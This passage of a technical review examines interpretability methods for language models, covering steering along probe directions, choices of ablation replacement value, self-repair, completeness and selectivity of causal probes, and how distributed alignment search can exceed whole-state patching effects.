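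The models' answers suggest that the information reaches the output somehow. In the largest model, the AUROC of the answer gap rose from 0.524, close to guessing, to 0.909 at the end of training. The study is good evidence that an accurate probe need not supply a steering direction, but it does not show that Pythia ignores the properties. A smaller replication on two sizes of another model, OLMo-2, found the same ordering, but Xun rates it as weak.

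Steering along the mean difference doesn't guarantee an effect either. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied whether Gemma 3 4B distinguishes paper gains and losses from those realised by closing the account. People tend to take more risk after a paper loss than after a realised one. Walsh and Barkett used 756 pairs of prompts to compute the difference between the model's average states for the two kinds, and this difference also separated them in new prompts. Steering along it left the median wager unchanged at every strength. The mean wager, on a scale from 1 to 1,000 francs, rose by 7 francs at a strength of +50 and by 12 at −50, so reversing the steering did not reverse the effect.

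This null result can't come from confusing probe weights with the pattern. A separate comparison suggests that Gemma made little use of the distinction. Within pairs of matched prompts, the difference in readings had almost no correlation with the difference in wagers (r = 0.07). But when Walsh and Barkett steered the model on the simpler question of whether an outcome was realised, the share of "realised" answers rose only from 14 to 20 per cent and accuracy stayed near chance, so they have not clearly shown that the direction controls anything.

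### Changing the output and controlling it

Steering can also change a model's output without controlling it. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) found this in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, which studied models that write a program by repeatedly revising a partly hidden text. They computed the difference between the average internal states for programs that passed their tests and for programs that failed, then steered one of the models, DiffuCoder-7B, in both directions along that difference.

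Without steering, 43.3 per cent of the programs passed, and steering in random directions left the figure almost the same, at 42.9 per cent. Steering towards failure lowered it to 29.8 per cent, but steering towards success also lowered it, to 38.8 per cent, so the first drop is not enough to conclude that the direction controls correctness. In a later test on 30 tasks, the model solved 15 without steering, 14 when steered towards success and 5 when steered towards failure.

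Miglani and colleagues suggest that a general signal of correctness is too coarse to repair a program. One program might need a different boundary condition and another a different algorithm, and a single direction can't supply both. Breaking a working program doesn't require such specific changes. The failure direction did more harm than random directions, so the model is sensitive to it, but the experiment gives no evidence that the model uses it to write correct code.

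Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, separate disruption from control by counting how often an intervention changes the model's action and how often the new action is the intended one. Their agent, the language model gpt-oss-20b, moves through a grid to collect a key and unlock a door. It reasons in text and then chooses left, right, up or down. The researchers intervened on the states at up to 12 of the last reasoning tokens.

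Adding a direction associated with an action produced that action in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction. Copying a small part of the state from a run that favoured another action never produced the intended change. Copying the entire state at all tokens changed 25.0 per cent of actions, and 20.8 per cent of actions changed to the one from the source run. More than four fifths of the changes therefore matched the source run, compared with about a third expected by chance.

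Skipping one attention or MLP module changed up to 29.2 per cent of actions, more than copying the states did. But skipping a module has no intended action, so these changes show only that the model is easy to disturb there. When the states were copied, the changes followed the source, which shows that the states carried information about which action to take.

These results are weaker evidence about whether a readable direction can steer the model. The readout at this site was nonlinear and predicted how settled the model was on an action, not which action it preferred, so there was little reason to expect it to provide a way to choose the action. Okcu and colleagues also had no steering direction known to work in this model, and they conclude only that the edits they tried did not reliably control it.

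### Where the answer is already present

An intervention in a late layer can produce the intended output only because the state there already contains the answer. Suppose a model answers multiple-choice questions whose correct option is always B. The direction found by a late-layer probe for whether the model has seen enough evidence may be nearly the same as the direction that raises the logit for "B". Steering along that direction will produce the right answer, but only because the researcher has added the answer to the state.

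Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026) faced this question in *Have I Seen Enough?*, a study of models that answer questions about videos. They trained probes to predict what they call readiness, which is whether the frames shown so far contained the evidence needed to answer the question. They wanted to know whether increasing readiness would make a model answer instead of choosing the option to report that there was not enough evidence yet.

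Before intervening, Ben-Ami and colleagues also trained probes at every layer to predict the letter of the model's answer. In late layers these probes had an AUROC above 0.99. In every layer where the readiness probe had an AUROC above about 0.72, the letter probe had an AUROC of at least 0.90. Ben-Ami and colleagues excluded those layers and chose one near the middle. At the layer with the best readiness probe, they could not have told a change in readiness from a change in the answer. The exclusion isn't perfect, since a linear probe could miss an answer stored in a nonlinear form.

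They then compared states from matched clips with and without the evidence, and found 32 directions that captured the main differences. They moved the state for each clip without the evidence along those directions towards the state for its partner. As a control, they made an edit of the same size towards the state for a different clip's partner. Matching the size for each example mattered because an earlier comparison that matched only the number of edited units had inflated one effect by about half.

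In Qwen3-VL-8B, the edit turned 101 refusals into answers, compared with three for the control. In InternVL3.5-8B, the same procedure at the same site turned 91 refusals into answers, compared with seven for the control. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the effect grew with the strength of the edit and exceeded the effects of all 35 alternative directions, while the distribution of answers among the options stayed within a preset margin. This is evidence that the edit controlled whether the model answered without favouring particular answers.

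Removing readiness by subtracting the same 32 directions, however, changed the model broadly, and no more specifically than a control edit of the same size. Ben-Ami and colleagues therefore conclude that adding readiness at this site is enough to make the models commit to an answer, but they do not conclude that the models need these directions to do so.

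## Whether ablation measures the missing part or the network's reaction

Ben-Ami and colleagues could interpret the effect of adding readiness to a model, but not the effect of removing it. Removal is harder to interpret because the later layers still need an input, so the researcher has to replace the old value with another, which can do damage of its own. The later layers then recompute from the altered state, and their reaction can hide the loss or add to it. The measured drop in performance combines the loss itself, any damage from the replacement, and the later layers' reaction.

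### What to put in place of the removed value

Suppose a component outputs 11 when the input is a question and 9 when it is a statement, and the two are equally common. A later step subtracts 10 from this output and adds the result to a score that would otherwise be 4, so questions score 5 and statements score 3. The table shows the scores under four kinds of ablation.

| Replacement | What the experiment asks | Question's score | Statement's score |
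|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 5 | 3 |
| Zero | What if the component outputs nothing at all? | −6 | −6 |
| Mean (10) | How much depends on its variation around its average? | 4 | 4 |
| Its value on a random input (resampling) | What if it responds to some other input? | 5 or 3 | 5 or 3 |
| Optimised constant (10) | How well can the rest do without its information about this input? | 4 | 4 |

Zero ablation lowers the question's score by 11, although the component contributes only 1. The later step treats 10 as neutral, so a zero acts as a signal for "statement" ten times stronger than any real statement produces. Resampling inserts only values that the component actually produces, but each carries information about another input. The average squared error is 101 for zero ablation, 2 for resampling and 1 for the mean. The optimised constant is the one that minimises this error, which in this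 example is the mean.

Mean ablation can mislead too. A component that outputs only +1 or −1 may have a mean of 0, which it never outputs. If a component outputs 10 on every input, mean ablation changes nothing, even if the later layers would fail without that 10. Zero ablation would reveal this dependence.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of harm: deletion, which removes information about the current input, and spoofing, which inserts false information. Zero, mean and resample ablation all insert values that don't depend on the current input, so each deletes all the information the component carried about it. Any difference in harm between them must therefore come from spoofing. A random replacement can't do better on average than the best single constant, so optimising the constant gives the lowest loss that any such ablation can reach.

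They measured loss as how far ablation moved GPT-2 Small's predictions from its original ones on sentences like the one about Mary and John. For the median attention head or MLP, the loss under the optimised constant was 11.1 per cent of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7 per cent of that under resampling and 33.0 per cent of that under mean ablation. By this reasoning, spoofing caused nearly nine tenths of the loss from zeroing a typical component.

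The choice of replacement value also changes which components look important. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking of components with the ranking from patching in values from a matched prompt with different names. The rank correlation was 0.907 for the optimised constant, about 0.83 for the mean and for resampling, and 0.590 for zero. However, if every prompt in a dataset had the same answer, the optimised constant could supply that answer, and a component that normally produces it would look unimportant.

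*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts these replacements on a single scale. It pairs each input with one of the opposite class. A dose of +1 leaves the component's value unchanged, 0 moves it to the midpoint of the pair, and −1 gives it the value from the other input. In the example above, zeroing the component on a question is a dose of −10. A researcher who zeroes several components is therefore likely to give each a different dose without knowing it.

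### The same drop from a backup and a counterweight

Even with a good replacement value, ablation also measures the network's reaction. Suppose a component adds 3 to the correct answer's logit, and a backup adds 2 only when that component is missing. Ablating the component lowers the logit from 3 to 2. This drop of 1 is the component's total effect, which includes the reaction of later layers. Its direct effect, the amount it adds to the logit itself, is 3.

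*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the ablated component's direct effect. Here that is −1 − (−3) = 2, the amount the backup supplied.

A network without a backup can give the same numbers. Suppose the component adds 3 to the logit and a later counterweight responds to it by subtracting 2, so the logit is normally 1. Removing the component also reduces the counterweight's contribution to zero, so the logit falls to 0. The drop is again 1, and self-repair is again 2.

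| Operation | Logit with a backup | Logit with a counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 + 0 = 3 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Ablate the component | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Ablate it and hold the other part at its original value | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 − 2 = −2 |
| Ablate both | 0 | 0 |
| Ablate only the other part | 3 | 3 |

Ablating the component while holding the other part at its original value shows the component's full contribution of 3 in both networks. Ablating both parts distinguishes the networks, because the logit falls by 3 if there is a backup but only by 1 if there is a counterweight. Ablating only the other part also distinguishes them, because it has no effect on the network with the backup but raises the logit from 1 to 3 in the network with the counterweight.

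### Measurements from 2023 to 2026

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) made the best-known early measurements in *The Hydra Effect*. They studied a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that test factual recall. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts and measured how later layers changed.

After one attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, and later MLPs that normally lowered the answer's logit lowered it less. At middle layers, these two effects together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Compensation tracked the ablated layer's direct effect most closely at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit explained 92 per cent of the variance. In this clearest case of the "Hydra effect", nearly all of the compensation came from MLPs lowering the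 answer's logit less, rather than from a later attention layer acting as a backup.

Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. Self-repair was common in later layers but incomplete on average. It also varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes exceeded the loss. Some of it involved no other component at all. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the final state by a factor proportional to its length. Ablating a head often shortens the state, so the division shrinks everything else less than before. If S and S′ are the factors before and after ablation, and no other component reacts, then

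change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head lowers the logit to 14.5, and rescaling raises it to 14.79. The logit therefore falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so rescaling offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. Zero ablation tends to change the length of the residual stream most. Zeroing one head in Pythia-160M sometimes raised the correct answer's logit, even though the head had been supporting that answer. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation or keeping the scaling factor fixed.

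Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separate these effects with an exact account:

drop in output = contribution removed − suppression released − change in other components − change from rescaling

Gupta and colleagues ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL that retrieve the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. Other heads, called copy-suppression heads, normally lower the logit of the name the model is about to choose. After the ablation, the rest of the network restored 0.97 logits. Weaker copy suppression supplied 0.32 of this, and changes in all other components supplied 0.51.

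The amount of repair depended heavily on the size of the model. Gupta and colleagues compared Pythia models at a point where the ablated heads had contributed 0.5 logits. The smallest, with 410 million parameters, restored about 0.55 logits, so its preference for the right name slightly increased. The largest, with 12 billion, restored only about 0.12, so its preference fell by 0.38. Someone who looked only at the output would conclude that these heads matter only in the large model, although the ablation removed the same contribution from both. One reason for the difference is that copy suppression in ordinary runs was much stronger in the small model, at 1.1 logits against 0.2, so ablation could reduce it by more.

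Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general is the release of counterweights. In four models that judge statements true or false, they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the model's preference for the right verdict. They changed the dose to these neurons in steps and measured how much each of 81 later neurons and directions contributed to the verdict. For 68 of them, the contribution followed a straight line between doses of +1 and −1:

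contribution = a + γ × dose

Fifty-two of the 68 had a negative slope γ, so they contributed more as the original signal weakened. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at two doses in between. This is evidence against a backup that switches on only when the signal falls below some threshold.

It is weaker evidence against backups in general, because Ahmad and colleagues call anything with a negative slope a counterweight, and a backup can have a negative slope too. In the example with a contribution of 3, a backup that rises steadily from 0 to 2 as the dose falls from +1 to 0 has a slope of −2, and so does a counterweight that rises from −2 to 0. Only their contributions in the unaltered run distinguish them. The 81 neurons and directions were also a special group, since each strongly promotes or suppresses words for truth or falsehood. In GPT-2 Small, only seven of the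 ten heads tested on the task with names followed the law, so the law does not account for every response.

### Why steering at one layer can fade

Self-repair might also cancel an addition to the state. *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, May 2026) describes a possible case. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B rate stories for emotions such as happiness and fear, and trained linear probes to predict the ratings from the model's states. They then steered the model along the happiness probe's weights. Steering at one layer raised the probe's reading there, but the effect disappeared within a few layers and the model's ratings did not change. When they steered at every layer from 7 to 14, the effect lasted to the output. They attribute the fading of the single-layer effect to self-repair.

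Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a mechanism that could cause this. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added, even in ordinary runs. The next layer opposed a layer's contribution more strongly when they doubled it, and sometimes pushed in the missing direction when they removed it. Along many of the strongest directions in a layer's contribution, the next layer cancelled a small push almost completely, but along others it amplified the push by about half. Whether steering lasts may therefore depend on its direction.

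This correction can't explain all self-repair, because Patrawala and colleagues did not find it in GPT-2, where others have measured self-repair. Llama also doesn't correct for all steering. Bigelow and colleagues found that steering along the mean difference worked at a single layer. The direction of the mean difference can be quite different from that of the probe's weights.

The fading also has other possible explanations. Each layer's probe has its own weights, so a later probe's reading could return to normal while the added vector is still in the residual stream. Measuring how much of that vector remains at each layer would settle this. Steering at eight layers also adds more in total than steering at one, so a fair comparison would include steering at one layer with a vector of the same total size.

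### Completeness and selectivity

Some interventions target a property rather than a component. They should change that property fully and leave others alone. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, a study they later revised, measure both. They apply validation probes to the altered state, having trained these probes on different data from the probes that guide the intervention. Completeness measures how close the reading for the target property comes to the intended one:

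completeness of a switch to a new value = 1 − δ(reading, new value)

completeness of a removal = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) × δ(reading, equal odds)

Here k is the number of values the property can take, and δ is the total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Selectivity measures how little the reading for another property changes:

selectivity = 1 − δ(reading after, reading before) / m

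where m is the largest change possible. (This is not the selectivity that Hewitt and Liang measured with control tasks.)

Suppose a researcher tries to remove grammatical number, and the probe still gives "singular" a probability of 90 per cent. The distance from equal odds is 0.4, so completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the reading for another property moves from 80:20 to 60:40, the distance is 0.2 and the largest possible distance, m, is 0.8, so selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. Canby and colleagues combine the two scores into reliability, their harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. An intervention that does nothing is perfectly selective, but its reliability is zero if its completeness is zero.

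They tested BERT on sentences with a missing verb, such as "The boy with the keys ___". The target property was the grammatical number (singular or plural) of the subject ("boy"), and the other property was that of the noun just before the gap ("keys"). The table gives results for the last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

| Method | What it does to the target property | Completeness | Selectivity |
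|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Removes it with a series of linear classifiers | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| RLACE | Removes it from as few directions as possible | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| AlterRep | Switches its value using INLP's classifiers | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| FGSM | Switches its value using a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 |

The two removal methods preserved the other property but left much of the target in place. FGSM changed the target almost completely but badly damaged the other property. Larger FGSM changes increased completeness but reduced selectivity. AlterRep had the best balance in this layer, but no method was reliable in every layer. Nonlinear methods did better in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep did better in layers 10 to 12.

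INLP and AlterRep use the same classifiers, so the gap between them must come from the difference between removing a value and switching it. Canby and colleagues suggest that the gap arises partly because every subject in an English sentence has grammatical number. A validation probe has not been trained on states without number, so its readings of them may be unreliable. INLP's low completeness could therefore reflect the probe's response to unfamiliar states as well as information left in the state.

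The more complete interventions also tended to have a larger effect on BERT's choice of verb, so a small effect after an incomplete removal is weak evidence that a model doesn't use the property. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same scores to Llama-3-8B and Pythia-70M and reports perfect completeness for its own method, HDMI. A perfect score shows only that a validation probe reads the intended value.

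### Conditions for a sound ablation

The replacement value should suit the question. To test whether a model uses grammatical number, a researcher could replace a state with its average over matched singular and plural sentences, which keeps whatever the sentences share. Zero is appropriate for testing whether the model can do without a component entirely, but it can reduce performance more than necessary. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) pruned a model and had to keep more components under zero ablation than under mean ablation to preserve performance.

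Random controls should match the size of the change as well as the number of directions. States vary far more along some directions than others, so removing ten high-variance directions can do much more damage than removing ten random ones, whatever the high-variance ones encode. A closer control moves each state as far as the real ablation, but in a random direction.

Researchers can test for backup components by ablating them together with the target. *Causal Interventions*, an online guide, recommends this and describes the effect of ablating one component as a lower bound on its causal role. The lower bound holds only if the replacement value does no damage of its own, and the example with a zero shows how badly it can fail. Ablating more components also does more general damage, so a joint ablation needs a control that ablates the same number of components, using ones that did not respond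 to the first ablation. Gupta and colleagues used a similar control when they held responding heads at their original values. They also chose these heads on one set of prompts and tested them on another, which avoids selecting heads that responded by chance.

Finally, the researcher needs to check that the property is gone and that its correlates remain. If singular subjects in the data usually come with singular nouns before the verb, a validation probe for the subject's number may partly detect the other noun's number. Canby and colleagues therefore balanced the probes' training data so that the two were independent. Running the probes on later layers also helps, because those layers can rebuild a removed property, as Elazar and colleagues found with BERT.

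## Whether the effect of a learned intervention belongs to the network

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which part of a state to patch, whereas an ablation removes something the researcher chose in advance. DAS is trained to change the output, so some of the change may come from the training. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a patched run's output usually falls between those of the base and source runs. Learned patches often push the output past that of the source run. For example, the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues learned in GPT-2 Small changed the output more than copying the whole state did.

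Researchers usually take a larger effect as stronger evidence that a part of the state carries the property. By that standard, this direction would carry more of the property than the whole state that contains it. To find where the excess effect comes from, Tanyel and Ayvaz compare each learned patch with patching the whole state at the same site.

### Why the whole state is a fair reference

Suppose a model is given "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is" and favours "great" as the next word. If we replace "sweet" with "vile" and "cherished" with "hated", it favours "terrible". We can measure this preference by the log odds, here the logit of "terrible" minus the logit of "great". The total effect, T, is the change in the log odds when the whole input changes from the first review to the second.

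Whole-state patching copies everything the network computed at a site, including whatever part DAS would select, and it involves no training that could inflate the result. Control tasks and random networks also guard against misleading results, but they test a whole task or a whole network, so neither shows how much the trained network itself passes on through a particular site.

At some sites, the effect of whole-state patching is known in advance. Copying the final state (the last layer's output at the last position) from the source run reproduces that run's output, so the effect is exactly T. Copying every position of one layer also has effect T, if the two inputs line up token by token. When only one position inside the network is copied, later layers also take input from the other positions, which still come from the base run, so the effect has to be measured. In the film review, copying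 the layer 2 state at one of the two changed words has roughly half the effect of copying the entire layer.

### How a part can exceed the whole

Let Δ be the source state minus the base state, and let w be the gradient of the log odds, which says how strongly the output responds to a small change in each number of the state. To first order, meaning that we treat the output as a straight-line function of the state, the effects are

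whole-state patch: w·Δ

patch along a direction d of length one: (w·d)(d·Δ)

The second formula multiplies how far the patch moves the state along d by how strongly the output responds to that movement. If we split the state space into perpendicular directions, the parts of Δ along them add up to Δ, so their effects add up to the effect of Δ. One part can therefore have a larger effect than Δ only if the other parts combined have the opposite effect on the output.

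In Tanyel and Ayvaz's two-number example, the input changes only the first number, so Δ = (1, 0). But the output depends equally on both, so w = (1, 1).

| What the patch copies | Change to the state | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Part along the change, (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Part along the gradient, (1, 1)/√2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| Part along the direction halfway between them | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
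| The rest | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The halfway direction has the largest effect of any single direction because it raises the second number by 0.354, although the input never changes that number. Copying the rest of the state lowers the second number by the same amount, so the two changes cancel when the whole state is copied. The extra 0.207 is a real change in the output, but it doesn't show that the halfway direction isolates the property better than (1, 0) does. If the output depended only on the second number, copying the whole state would have no effect, but copying the halfway direction would still have an effect of ½, as with the dormant pathway in the three-number network.

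The largest effect depends on the angle θ between the change and the gradient. As a multiple of the whole-state effect, it is

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

This maximum is 1 when the two point the same way, 1.207 at 45 degrees and about 3.4 at 80 degrees. The network and the inputs fix it, but the training objective determines how close a learned direction comes to it. DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which is the negative log of the probability of the source's answer. Cross-entropy keeps falling as that probability rises towards 1, even after it passes the probability the model gives on the source input. An objective that penalises the squared difference between the patch's effect and T does not reward overshooting T.

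### Changing only the objective

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this at the final state, where the reference is exact, on 90 tasks and fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. In 1,124 of the 1,168 model-task combinations, some single direction could exceed T. DAS trained with cross-entropy exceeded T in 1,096 of those, and its median effect ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times T across models. When DAS was trained from the same starting directions with the squared-error objective, its effect differed from T by a median of 3.0 per cent. The network, inputs and starting points were the same, so the difference must come from the objective.

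The geometry also held up well. In tasks where every pair contrasts the same two answers, the median angle between change and gradient was 79.7 degrees, for which the formula gives a maximum of about 3.3 times T. Angles measured on the training pairs predicted the maximum effect on test pairs with a median error of 2.1 to 5.6 per cent per model. (These figures leave out Gemma-2-9B, which caps its logits and so departs further from a straight line.)

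Of the 28 cases in which cross-entropy did not exceed T although it could have, 27 use sentences from *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), which compares DAS with activation patching on grammatical tasks. These sentences test words such as "ever", which need a word such as "no" earlier in the sentence. The base answer was always "ever", and the models already gave it a probability of well under 1 per cent. Most of the possible gain in log odds came from making "ever" even less likely. Cross-entropy hardly rewards this, so DAS stopped short of the possible gain.

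Overfitting does not explain the excess. On held-out prompts about facts such as the language of a city, DAS still exceeded T in 223 of the 224 cases with room to do so. A shift that works on every pair also works on new pairs, whether or not the network normally makes that shift. The excess was less robust when the test sentences used different grammatical constructions from the training sentences. There was room to exceed T in only 97 of those 210 cases.

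The other explanation is that a second property changes along with the first and counteracts its effect on the output. In some published pairs, the subject changes from "senators" to "minister", which changes both the noun and its number. Tanyel and Ayvaz built new pairs that differ only in number, and DAS exceeded T in all 84 cases. Changing only the noun had no effect on average.

### Sites inside the network

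Most published experiments patch one position in a middle layer, where patching the whole state usually has an effect smaller than T. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared whole-state patches with DAS patches trained with cross-entropy in six models with up to a billion parameters, at 18,221 sites that the change in the input could reach. The DAS patches had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of these sites, by a median of 0.14 T.

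A site can look unimportant on its own if it only works together with another. In the circuit that Heimersheim and Nanda describe, C needs both A and B, so restoring A alone does nothing. To account for this, Tanyel and Ayvaz also measured what each site adds when the whole state of one other region of the sentence is patched in the same layer, and used the better of the two results as the reference. DAS still exceeded this reference at 15,998 sites. At 4,300 sites, DAS had a significant positive effect where the whole state had none, even by the better of its two results. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04 T, though one in ten was above 0.43 T.

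Much of the excess passes through attention. An attention head scores each position and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. A position's score must rise by about 4.6 to bring its weight from 1 per cent to one half. Whole-state patching raises the score only as far as the head responds to the actual change between the two inputs. A learned direction can raise it even when the head does not respond to that change, for the same reason that the halfway direction in the example could move the second number. The head then attends to a position it would otherwise have nearly ignored.

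To measure this, Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated each patch with all later attention weights held at their values in the base run. This removed 58 per cent of the amount by which the total effect of DAS exceeded that of whole-state patching, but only 10 per cent of the total effect of whole-state patching itself. The excess therefore depends far more on changes in attention weights than what the network ordinarily passes on does.

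Attention also limits the first-order theory. *AtP* (2024), which studies fast estimates of patching effects, shows that a straight-line approximation to attention is especially poor where an attention weight is close to 0 or 1. DAS exceeded the theory's predicted maximum at 4,894 sites, and holding attention fixed removed 85 per cent of DAS's effect at those sites, so the sum rule explains the results at the final state much better than those inside the network. The comparison with the whole state does not depend on the rule, since researchers can measure both effects directly.

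The training objective also matters inside the network. Training with a squared error toward T still overshot the whole-state effect, by a median of 0.09 T, because most single sites pass on less than T. Training with a squared error toward each site's whole-state effect ended up close to that effect. Untrained directions behaved as the geometry suggests. Outside one group of tasks, patching along the average change in the state gave 0.88 times the total whole-state effect, patching along the average gradient gave 0.93 times, and patching along the direction halfway between them gave 2.11 times. So a direction can exceed the whole-state effect without being trained, but training with cross-entropy tends to find directions that do.

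### What a ranking of methods measures

These results bear on how researchers judge which method best finds properties. In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) compared seven methods on 29 grammatical tasks. In one task, a model should continue "The author near the senators" with "is" and "The authors near the senators" with "are". A method's score is how far patching along the direction it supplies moves the log odds towards the source's answer, using the best position in each layer and averaging over layers. They concluded that DAS "consistently finds the most causally-efficacious features".

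They also checked whether DAS could do well on an arbitrary task. They replaced the two answers with unrelated words, "dog" and "give", and subtracted the score on this control from the original score. The result, which they call selectivity, adapts the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang designed for probes. These are the averages for Pythia-31M:

| Patch | Score | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS direction | 5.82 | 2.75 |
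| Whole state | 2.44 | 2.63 |
| Probe's weights | 2.22 | 2.63 |
| Mean difference | 1.80 | 2.03 |
| Random direction | 0.02 | 0.03 |

DAS scored more than twice as high as the whole state but was hardly more selective. In the six larger models, the probe was more selective than DAS. Arora and colleagues suggested that much of the advantage of DAS comes from its access to the model's outputs during training.

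Some of their individual results are hard to explain any other way. In one task, Pythia-14M chose correctly between "ever" and "never" only 38 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. Whole-state patching scored 0.10 on that task, multiplying the odds of the source's answer by about 1.1, while DAS scored 5.50, multiplying them by about 245. The model is very unlikely to have had such a strong mechanism for a distinction it did not make.

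Tanyel and Ayvaz find that the median DAS score was between 2.1 and 3.1 times the whole-state score across all nine model sizes. They also found that the released code swapped the token positions of the base and source sentences, so it sometimes patched the wrong word on 19 of the 29 tasks. When they corrected this and reran the five smallest models, the score for the mean-difference method rose from 0.58–0.78 times the whole-state score to 0.96–0.98 times, and the probes reached 0.96–1.00 times. The correction removes most of the apparent weakness of these two simpler methods on these tasks. DAS still scored well above the whole state, so its remaining lead is an excess over the effect that the whole state produces.

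A map of where DAS succeeds can still be partly right. Arora and colleagues inferred that Pythia-1B moves information about a negative such as "no" to the word "that", then to the auxiliary verb and then to the main verb. Patching the whole state shows the same path. But by layers 6 to 8, the network has moved most of the information away from the negative, and patching the whole state there has an effect of at most 0.06 T, while DAS still has an effect of 1.1 to 1.4 T.

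Other rankings count how often the patch produces the intended answer. Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) report in *MIB*, a benchmark of interpretability methods, that DAS does best at locating variables. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a competition built on that benchmark, reports substantial improvements from nonlinear methods. Those improvements could reflect better localisation or a larger excess. Counting answers can hide the excess. For example, at the final state, both DAS and whole-state patching got every test pair right in 317 of the cases in which the effect of DAS was above T.

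One well-known case of a direction outscoring the whole state is uncertain. The sentiment direction scored 109.8 per cent, where the whole state scores exactly 100, but the experiment used fewer than 30 test prompts per model. When Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the code on the same model, the average score was 114.7 per cent, with an interval from 85.0 to 137.4. The interval was not wholly above 100 per cent for any of the seven models they tried. The evidence that a direction can outscore the whole state therefore comes from the large comparisons, which do not depend on this example.

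### Reporting the two effects together

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose three steps for anyone who reports a learned effect at a site:

1. Measure the whole-state effect at the same site, either alone or as the amount the site adds alongside one other region, whichever is larger on the training pairs.
2. Report the learned effect divided by this reference, with an interval. If the interval is above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective chose, and don't count it as further evidence about the site.
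3. If the reference is not clearly above zero, don't treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the learned patch with attention held fixed. The whole check needs at most five patched runs per test pair and no further training. The table shows the results for the film review in Qwen2.5-0.5B, with effects as multiples of T. The last row comes from a different sentence, about a doctor and a vaccination.

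| Site | DAS | Whole-state reference | Ratio | DAS, attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.102 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| Final state | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 | About 0 | – | 0.43 |

At layer 10, the network has mostly stopped relying on the position of "cherished", since patching the whole state there moves the answer by only about a tenth of T. The DAS patch at the same position has an effect of 0.86, which alone would suggest that the verb still carries most of the sentiment. Holding attention fixed reduces that effect to 0.09, so the direction works mainly by making later layers attend to the verb again. At "sweet" in layer 8, the whole-state and DAS patches have similar effects.

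The excess at the final state does not involve attention, since no attention module comes after it. The effect at "very" is also mostly independent of attention, although patching the whole state there has almost no effect. The ratio of 0.62 in the first row does not count against DAS, because the reference may include a contribution from a second region that the DAS patch lacked.

### Where the reference can mislead

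Whole-state patching involves no learning, but it is still an intervention. When it covers only some of a layer's positions, it combines states from two inputs. In Pythia-410M, patching the whole states at the adjective and the verb moved the sentiment answer by 120.3 per cent of T at layer 14 and 121.7 per cent at layer 15, so the mixture changed the output more than the source review did. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a similar problem with circuits, which can seem to recover more than the full performance when researchers leave out components that normally lower it. At sites that cover only part of a layer, the comparison shows how much of an effect comes from selecting a direction, but not whether the rest would occur in an ordinary run. Either patch might also activate hidden pathways like those Grant and colleagues describe.

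Whole-state patching can also hide effects that cancel. Suppose a network answers "true" only if both of its inputs are 1, with (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source. The answer is "false" for both, so copying the whole state doesn't change the answer. Copying only the first input gives (1, 1), and the answer becomes "true". The network therefore uses the first input, yet someone who followed the third step would dismiss the result. Tanyel and Ayvaz correctly argue that the output receives only the net effect of everything at a site, but the net effect can be zero even when the network uses individual variables stored there.

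Using (1, 1) as the source solves the problem in this case, because the two inputs then differ only in the variable of interest and whole-state patching also gives "true". The check therefore works best on pairs that differ in one property and whose intended answer is the model's answer on the source input. Some benchmarks deliberately use pairs that require one attribute of a city to change while the others stay the same. Whole-state patching changes all of them, so it should fail there, and a learned part's better performance is not evidence of an excess.

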